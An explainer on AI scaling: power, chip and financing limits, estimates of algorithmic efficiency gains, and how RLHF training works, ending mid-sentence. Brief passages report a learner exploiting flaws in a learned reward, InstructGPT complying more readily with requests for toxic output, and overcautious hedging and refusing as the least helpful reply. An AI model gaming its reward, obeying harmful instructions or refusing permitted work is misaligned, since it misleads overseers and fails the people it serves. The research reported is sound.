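Electricity was a small part of the cost of GPT-4, so the price of power is unlikely to keep developers from training larger models. Getting enough power to one place quickly is harder. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) estimates that GPT-3's training used 1,287 megawatt-hours. Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, has a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and at full load would use that much energy in 70 minutes. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months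 since mid-2024, and that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Power has not stopped the growth so far. Computing capacity also doubles faster than power capacity, so each watt supports more computing every year. A developer who can't get enough power in one place can spread a run over several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, though this is less efficient.

The supply of chips is a tighter constraint. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Its *Data Insights* traces the 2025 shortage to fast memory and to packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit, rather than to the processors themselves.

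Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts the growth in computing power that developers use for frontier runs at about 2.4-fold a year, almost the same as the growth in the world's stock of Nvidia chips. Frontier runs can grow faster than the stock only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. The five could roughly double their combined share, which would allow about one extra year of growth at recent rates. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as chip production allows.

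Money is the limit that has changed most since 2018, when the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies alone will spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and they still can't meet demand. Five of them, including Oracle, were on course to spend more on buildings and equipment in the third quarter than their businesses brought in, so they have to borrow or draw on savings. Computing infrastructure accounted for 1.4% of US economic output in early 2026, twice its earlier share.

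The developers' own bills have grown just as fast. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In August, Epoch concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, though that judgement does not extend to the next decade.

Cottier and colleagues found that the price of the hardware behind a frontier model grew 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued from GPT-4's $800 million, the hardware would cost about $26 billion at the start of 2027. New Carlisle, at $35 billion, shows that companies are already willing to build on that scale. By the start of 2030, the hardware for one model would cost about $400 billion, more than half of what the largest cloud companies are spending on all their AI infrastructure this year. Unless AI revenue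 grows at a similar rate, spending will have to slow before then.

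## How better algorithms multiplied the computing power

Limits on chips, text and money matter less if each operation achieves more. Premise 4 is that better algorithms multiply what a given amount of compute can achieve, and hardly anyone doubts that they have done so. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho points out that OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU. Researchers disagree about how fast the multiplier grows and whether it would keep growing if compute did not.

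### What counts as a gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a given loss and a new one needs 5 × 10^21, the gain is 2. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. If a laboratory trains a model with 10^25 FLOP using methods 20 times more efficient than those of 2020, the model's effective compute is 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the amount needed to get the same result with 2020 methods.

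The cost of training a model can fall without a better algorithm, because newer chips, cheaper cloud computing and higher utilisation also reduce it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a contest in which the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in under a year, a factor of 184. The number of operations needed to reach that accuracy had fallen only tenfold in four years.

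Estimates of algorithmic progress can easily count the same gain twice. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a company that trains at 60% utilisation, drops to 40% when it buys more chips and has trouble connecting them, then returns to 60% through clever engineering. Its engineers might call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but utilisation is back where it started, and the new chips already count as growth in compute. Byrnes suspects this partly explains why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

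After allowing for cheaper hardware, the cost of running an open model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. Byrnes attributes most of this to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation can also inflate estimates of training efficiency, because they usually count only the small model's compute. According to Ho, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

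The open project nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing, roughly 600 times less than the approximately $43,000 it cost in 2019. Byrnes guesses that the reduction came from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better use of the hardware (2.5), better learning algorithms (5) and better data (8). If so, algorithms and data together cut the required computing 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

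### Measuring the pace

Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, measured how much compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet had an accuracy of 79.1% on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, where an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses. They trained more than a dozen networks, mostly from public code, and calculated the compute for each by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images it processed before it reached that accuracy.

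AlexNet took 90 passes through the training images. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took four passes and used half as many operations per image, so it needed 44 times less compute. Efficiency doubled every 16 months over those seven years, while Moore's law would have given a factor of 11. For the period up to 2018, Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 25-fold efficiency gain by the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs and concluded, more speculatively, that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold.

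The 44-fold figure depends partly on an arbitrary choice of how long to train AlexNet. The model had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have made the gain 30-fold. The figure also leaves out the advances that made AlexNet better than earlier systems, so Hernandez and Brown thought it underestimated progress. In translation, where they could compare only a few models, the Transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a system from three years earlier.

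The estimated rate of progress also depends on the chosen level of accuracy. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on ImageNet, counting only the top guess, halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every three weeks.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided choosing a level by fitting a single formula to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They used published and new measurements of how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They started from DeepMind's scaling law and let the effective number of parameters and tokens grow with the year of publication, Y:

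$$N_{\text{eff}}=N\,e^{a(Y-Y_0)},\qquad D_{\text{eff}}=D\,e^{b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates of progress in using parameters and data. Compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b and doubles every ln 2/(a + b) years. The paper's central estimates imply that a is about 0.06 and b about 0.90, which gives a doubling time of just under nine months. The researchers resampled the data many times and got a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

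Nearly all of this progress seems to come from better use of data, but the separate estimates of a and b are too noisy to rely on. Ho, the paper's lead author, has since said that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the gain from data to parameters. The estimate of the total gain was more stable.

The trend implies that from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Compute grew about a million-fold, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. In a second calculation, Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in prediction to larger models and datasets, and 5% to 40% to algorithms. They warned that no model in their data showed a gain anywhere near 22,000-fold.

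### How the multiplier enters a forecast

Epoch AI's figure for the growth of training compute is about 4.1-fold a year. If required compute halves every eight months, efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year. Over three years, effective compute then grows by

$$(4.1\times2.8)^3\approx 1{,}500$$

Compute alone would provide a factor of 69, and efficiency a factor of 22.

A forecaster can estimate how much compute some future ability would take with today's methods, then work out when effective compute will reach that amount. Suppose the ability needs a million times the compute of today's largest run. If efficiency grows g-fold a year, the wait in years is

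$$t=\frac{\ln 10^6}{\ln(4.1\,g)}$$

| Yearly gain in efficiency, g | Years until effective compute has grown a million-fold |
|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 9.8 |
| 1.3 | 8.3 |
| 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 |

Each of these values except the first has supporters. Byrnes estimates that changes to the learning algorithm since 2018, not counting the Transformer itself, have added about 30% a year. Ho now guesses tenfold a year with post-training included, with a range of 2 to 50. In a 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra originally put human-level AI at around 2050. Ho cites the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated progress in software.

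### Problems with the statistics

Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. But *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed to reach a given capability, while improvements shared by the whole field amounted to only 7.5-fold over the period the paper covers.

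These differences can bias the result in either direction. If the laboratories with the most data also have the best algorithms, some of the improvement from algorithms is attributed to data, and progress looks too slow. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found signs of the opposite error. The formula's exponent for training data is only 0.04, about a ninth of what experiments with a fixed algorithm suggest (0.37 in the corrected Chinchilla formula). The rate b is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. With the larger exponent, required compute would halve about every six years instead of every eight months. Ho calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", though Whitfill offers this only as a first estimate.

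Estimates for later years are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) looked at the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. It estimated that the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, including gains from post-training. This method can depend on very few models. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or 244 million-fold.

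### Gains that grow with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to look for the 22,000-fold gain. They swapped out one component at a time in a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
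| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalising signals before each layer's computation | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

The gains were small, and their combined effect was less than their product. When Gundlach and colleagues put four older components into the same Transformer, the separate results predicted that it would need 3.55 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. For the whole change from an LSTM, the main type of language model before the Transformer, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might work worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing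 parts one at a time therefore exaggerates how much each new one helps.

Some improvements were too hard to test in such small models. Published estimates put the gain at a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, up to 3 for better data, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these three factors together with 7.9 gives about 76, which is still nearly 300 times too small.

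Most of the missing gain could come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to each group's loss above an estimated floor of 1.9. Loss fell as compute to the power 0.093 for the Transformers and 0.067 for the LSTMs. Let f(C) be the gain at compute C, so that a Transformer trained with C/f(C) matches an LSTM trained with C:

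$$a_T\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right)^{-0.093}=a_L\,C^{-0.067}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(C)\propto C^{\,1-0.067/0.093}\approx C^{0.28}$$

The constants a_T and a_L set the height of the two curves. Because the Transformer's exponent is larger, its advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. If the exponents were equal, the advantage would be the same at every scale. In the experiments, it was 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. By contrast, modern Transformers improved with scale at almost the same rate as Transformers with older components.

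Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain, and moving from Kaplan's split between parameters and data to Chinchilla's gave a 3.7-fold gain. The second gain also grows with the compute budget, because Kaplan's rule makes models increasingly oversized. All the other improvements together contributed 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and Chinchilla's split account for 88% of the total. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

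The 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found explains less of the earlier estimate than their comparison suggests, because the two figures cover different periods. Theirs runs from 2012 to 2023, while the 22,000-fold gain calculated by Ho and colleagues runs from 2014 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues compare the two directly and find 6.5-fold left to explain. At Ho and colleagues' rate of 2.83-fold a year, the gain over eleven years would be about 93,000-fold, leaving 28-fold that better data and other ideas could help explain.

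### Why the baseline matters

Suppose developers had adopted mixture-of-experts Transformers and then changed nothing except the amount of compute, which kept growing at its usual rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of these models would appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. Measured against ordinary Transformers, the same models would always be twice as efficient, so they would show no progress.

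The formula that Ho and colleagues preferred ties progress to the publication date, so an old invention whose advantage increased as models grew can look like a series of new ones. With this formula, they estimated the Transformer's gain at only about 7-fold, and the formula allowed that gain to change very little with scale. Comparing small and large models from the same year could reveal the error, but newer models were also usually larger, which made the effects of date and size hard to separate. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents changed over time, and these fitted the data nearly as well.

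The rival account relies on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below about 10^17 FLOP, around five orders of magnitude short of the budgets Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain. If the difference between the two exponents is up to 25% smaller or larger than they measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even when the curves are made to match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Transformers have a bigger advantage on longer ones.

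Scale may matter even more than Gundlach and colleagues suggest. They treat mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Tillman, 2026) cites two studies that found larger gains that grow with compute. One found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but they suggest that the Transformer is not the only design whose advantage grows with scale.

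### The case for data and new ideas

Others think better data accounts for most of the improvement. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having nearly the same design. Millidge mainly credits Qwen3's developers' use of much more text suited to the tasks on which models are tested, including mathematics, code and exam-style questions generated by other models. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, and it can probably reproduce more obscure web content, such as old forum posts. Millidge admits to having little detailed evidence and proposes testing the explanation by training old and new designs on old and new data.

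Patel and Han's finding that newer data saved more compute than newer designs came from an experiment of this kind. Using the newest data and designs together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, well below the 2.8-fold in the worked example. The gains from data and design were mostly independent, so an old design also benefited from new data. Patel and Han don't conclude that research on models was unimportant. Much of it kept training stable and memory use manageable as models and clusters grew, which adds little to the efficiency of a tiny model but makes a very large run possible.

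These results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues because the studies measured different things. Patel and Han scored their models on question-answering tests, and developers can choose training text that helps with those. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predicted a fixed collection of web text, where exam-style training data would help much less. Training data is therefore a good explanation for fast progress on benchmarks, but a weaker one for the 22,000-fold estimate, which came from predicting Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank.

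The gains from curating data may also shrink with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper Tillman cites, claims that filtering helps small training runs but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, curated data would help developers with little compute most, the reverse of the pattern for Transformers.

New ideas are harder to rule out than either explanation suggests. A commenter on Byrnes's essay listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. One of them, an optimiser called Muon, reportedly doubles efficiency by itself. A member of the research team replied that the study stops in mid-2023 and deliberately leaves out such techniques. The commenter also noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of open models from 2023 on a common-sense test while using about a tenth of the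 compute. That could mean DeepMind had better methods, but Byrnes notes that Gopher's training text also contained about 20 times as much material from books.

### What changes if efficiency depends on scale

If most gains in efficiency grow with compute, premises 3 and 4 are not independent. The worked example multiplies 69 for compute by 22 for efficiency, but if compute had stayed fixed, the efficiency factor would have been smaller than 22. Tillman, using numbers from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025, given how compute actually grew. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and that slower gain came almost entirely from the switch to Transformers.

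Large laboratories would then gain the most from new algorithms and discover them more easily. An idea that helps only in a huge run may look useless in a small experiment. Small experiments can also make weak ideas look promising. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A laboratory with few chips therefore can't easily tell which ideas are worth pursuing. This strengthens the case for scaling first over spending the money on more researchers and fewer chips.

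Smaller developers still benefit. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that progress at the frontier came mainly from nearly 5,000 times more compute. The largest savings came below the frontier, where the compute needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. The paper measures ability rather than loss, so these savings can include gains from distillation and better data, which small developers can use without a huge training run of their own. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier, reaches the same results when progress depends on scale, though it assumes that at least some improvements keep spreading through the field.

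Scale-dependence also affects proposals to limit AI by capping the size of training runs. Tillman discusses a draft international agreement that would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP. The draft also calls for restrictions on research, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year. At that rate, after about six years a run at the cap could produce a model that would take 1,000 times more compute today. If most algorithmic gains need larger runs, the cap would slow algorithms as well as compute, and there would be less reason to restrict research. Governments would also find it hard to slow algorithms while letting compute grow, because more compute makes good ideas easier to notice; even a badly built Transformer, for example, would now easily beat an LSTM.

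*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) objects that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their laboratories were planning such runs. Under a lasting cap, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university groups already do to some extent. Past progress at a fixed scale would then be a poor guide to progress under a cap.

Training compute grew slowly after GPT-4, but models still became much more capable. The growing advantage of old inventions can't easily explain these gains, which are the closest thing to a test of that explanation. Ho thinks better data explains recent gains like these more easily, and post-training also helped.

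## Training on human feedback: how it works and what it added

A base model makes a poor product, however efficiently it is trained. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 instead produced three more writing assignments, one of them about a child with an imaginary friend. One writing exercise often follows another on web pages, so this was a sensible prediction of how the text would continue, though it was useless as an answer.

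Premise 5 is that human feedback turns such a model into a product whose revenue pays for more scaling. The technical part of this claim has strong support. It is less clear whether the feedback made the models more capable or made abilities they already had easier to use.

### From simulated backflips to summaries

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the learner did. For many tasks nobody can write a formula for the reward, although anyone can recognise a good result. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) derived the reward from people's comparisons instead. They showed people two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict the choices, and its predictions became the reward. Each comparison took three to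 five seconds, and about an hour of them was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People judged less than 1% of what the learner did.

The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind and saw the method as a step toward AI systems that pursue what people actually want, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began partly as safety research. Christiano and colleagues also found that people should keep comparing clips throughout training, because otherwise the learner could exploit mistakes in the learned reward.

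OpenAI then applied the method to text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out that next-token training treats an invented fact and a badly chosen synonym as the same kind of error. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries 61% of the time over those written by the people who wrote the posts. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

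Some of that advantage arose because the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time, roughly five percentage points less than before. That model also clearly beat the 1.3-billion-parameter one, so size still mattered when models were trained on feedback.

### One prompt, step by step

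In 2022 OpenAI extended the method from summaries to almost anything its customers asked for. The result was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues trained in three stages. In one of their examples, GPT-3 was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in, because a pumpkin is a strong magnet.

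The training starts with demonstrations. Given the pumpkin question, a labeller might write that the pumpkin would burst. OpenAI collected demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to predict them, just as the model had learned to predict web pages. After this supervised fine-tuning, the model usually answers a question instead of following it with more questions.

Next come comparisons, which take less effort than writing. The model produced between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a labeller ranked them. Ranking K answers gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine answers provide 36 comparisons. These comparisons train the reward model, a second language model, with 6 billion parameters, that outputs a single score instead of text. For each pair, its loss is

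$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the labeller preferred, y₂ is the other answer, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the labeller prefers y₁. Suppose the preferred answer, "it bursts", scores 2.0 and the other, "it bounces off", scores 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives a predicted probability of 82% and a loss of 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 18% and the loss 1.70, and training would raise the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. Chess ratings work on the same principle, as Christiano and colleagues noted, because the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. A difference of 1.5 in reward corresponds to about 260 Elo points.

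Reinforcement learning is the last stage, and it needs no new human answers. The model writes an answer to one of about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO slightly adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

In this formula, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the fine-tuned starting model gave to it. The constant β sets how strongly the model is penalized for drifting away from the starting model, and 𝔼 is the average over prompts and the model's own answers. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 100 times as likely as it was under the starting model, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46. The answer needs at least that much extra reward to justify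 the change. Without the penalty, the model could drift toward strange text that is unlike the reward model's training data and gets too high a score.

For a fixed reward model, calculus gives the ideal result of this training:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. This can make a rare answer common, but not one that the starting model would never give. With β at 0.1, a reward advantage of 1.5 multiplies an answer's odds by about 3 million. Real training only moves toward this ideal, but the formula is a useful guide to what RLHF can and can't do.

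Asked what happens if a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin, InstructGPT said that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, listed several factors that might matter, and mentioned only at the end that the cannonball might completely obliterate the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused this hedging by instructing labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

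OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. It chose people who did well on a screening test of how well they recognised harmful answers and responded to sensitive prompts. They were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Pairs of contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted the contractors' choices with 72% accuracy, about as well as another contractor would have.

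The labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. GPT-3 did better when its prompt included examples of how to follow instructions, but the labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. On tasks that required using only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A separate group of contractors, who had written none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did.

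In the best-known result, labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which was about 135 times larger. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on feedback was a better investment than training larger models. The result is only limited evidence against scaling first, because it measures which answers people liked on prompts that customers had sent. Nearly half of those prompts asked for a piece of writing and only about one in eight was an open question of fact, so a small model that followed instructions could often beat a more knowledgeable one that didn't. On a test of truthfulness, the small InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size, though the larger InstructGPT models did better than their GPT-3 counterparts.

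Customers' prompts also mattered because they differed from academic language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned other versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic tasks rewritten as instructions. InstructGPT beat both versions in nearly 80% of comparisons. Software can grade most of the academic tasks, such as classification, but customers mostly wanted text that only a reader can judge.

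Training on human feedback took very little compute compared with pretraining. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning used 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning used 60, together adding less than 2% to the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. These figures leave out experiments and the labellers' pay, but for a laboratory that had already paid for pretraining, feedback added relatively little expense.

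After reinforcement learning, the InstructGPT models scored lower than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the abilities a model loses when it is trained to behave as people want. A high alignment tax would be dangerous because developers would be tempted to skip the training that causes it.

The remedy was to keep some pretraining going. Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective that rewards the model for predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's training data:

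$$+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big]$$

The constant γ sets the weight of this added term. The term reduced the losses in performance on every test and had little effect on labellers' preferences. The model overtook GPT-3 on one test of common sense but still trailed it in translation and on two reading tests. A larger β, which would keep the model closer to its starting point, worked less well because it greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

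InstructGPT also became better at following harmful instructions. It wrote fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but its answers were much more toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for toxic ones. OpenAI had told labellers to put helpfulness first during training, and the model usually did what the user wanted.

### Anthropic's results by model size

Anthropic tried to train models to be both helpful and harmless. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to talk to models of up to 52 billion parameters and choose between two replies at each turn. Some workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke the model, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply so that the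 researchers could train against it.

The two goals conflicted because refusing is often the safest reply and the least helpful, so a reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. Larger reward models trained on both kinds handled the conflict better, and the resulting assistants could help with most requests and refuse harmful ones.

The alignment tax depended on model size. Small models lost accuracy on many standard tests after RLHF. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters gained accuracy when the prompt contained no examples and kept about the same accuracy when it contained some. RLHF also improved the programming scores of models that had already been trained on code, although the feedback was about ordinary conversation. Bai and colleagues warned that testing only small models would have led to the wrong conclusion about larger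 ones.

This supported the scaling-first strategy, because it implied that larger models would lose less capability when trained to behave well, and might lose none. However, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model still needed extra pretraining to limit the loss. The two laboratories used different data and training procedures, so size alone can't explain the difference in their results.

### More capable, or easier to use

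Experiments with GPT-3 had shown that a base model often needs a few solved examples in its prompt to perform a task well. In Bai and colleagues' results, RLHF improved the larger models' performance without such examples but not with them. Added knowledge or skill should have improved performance in both cases, so the results suggest that RLHF worked much as the examples did, by showing the model what the user wanted.

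OpenAI ran a more direct test with GPT-4, giving the base model and the final model the multiple-choice parts of a large set of exams. The table shows the average and some individual scores, in per cent.

| Exam | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry Olympiad, local round | 51.7 | 63.3 |
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5 | 67.5 |
| LSAT | 67.0 | 72.0 |
| AP Biology | 98.3 | 96.7 |
| SAT mathematics | 91.4 | 86.2 |
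| AP Art History | 72.5 | 66.2 |
| SAT writing | 90.9 | 84.1 |
| Average of all exams | 73.7 | 74.0 |

OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the base model's abilities. The average supports this, though scores on individual exams changed by up to 12 points. Many of those changes may be noise. The chemistry exam, for example, has only 60 questions, so its rise amounts to seven more correct answers. Multiple-choice questions are also where a base model needs the least help, because it only has to pick a letter. OpenAI left out the written answers because a model that follows instructions has an unfair advantage on them, but following instructions was what customers were paying for.

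*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that the benefits of RLHF run out sooner than those of pretraining, as one would expect if RLHF mainly brings out what a model can already do. The researchers trained more than 20 models of 9 billion to 200 billion parameters and tested them mainly on mathematics, programming and science questions. Scores rose quickly at the start of reinforcement learning and then levelled off, even though the reward kept climbing. Sampling four answers per prompt instead of one helped, but sampling 16 added little more. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain fell from 4.4% for the smallest model to 1.9% for the largest.

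That last comparison is slightly biased against RLHF, since the reward model stayed the same size while the models it scored grew about 22-fold. A strong model also has fewer easy mistakes to correct. Still, more data didn't reliably help either. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that adding more newly collected prompts noticeably lowered performance, apparently because good prompts were scarce.

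The evidence from 2020 to 2023 therefore supports a modest version of premise 5. Pretraining remained the source of a model's ability. RLHF made that ability usable at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining, and this was enough for a product such as ChatGPT.

### When a program can check the answer

Later reinforcement learning changed this division of labour. In mathematics and programming, software can check the answers, so developers don't need a model of human preferences. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since expanded to cover newer models, DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason solely from rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, without any human-written reasoning to imitate. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a longer process that starts with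 a few thousand readable examples, trains reasoning on checkable answers, and ends with a round of reinforcement learning that uses human preferences to make the model more helpful and harmless.

This kind of training also responds more predictably to compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly with mathematics problems. They found that the share of problems a model solved, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

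$$R_C-R_0=\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that the model approaches. The model has made half of its total gain when C reaches C_mid, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the second half. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. Unlike the scaling laws for pretraining, this formula describes one model and one set of problems, so a laboratory near the ceiling has to change something other than compute to improve further.

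Researchers disagree about whether such training creates new ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares trained models with their base models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent,

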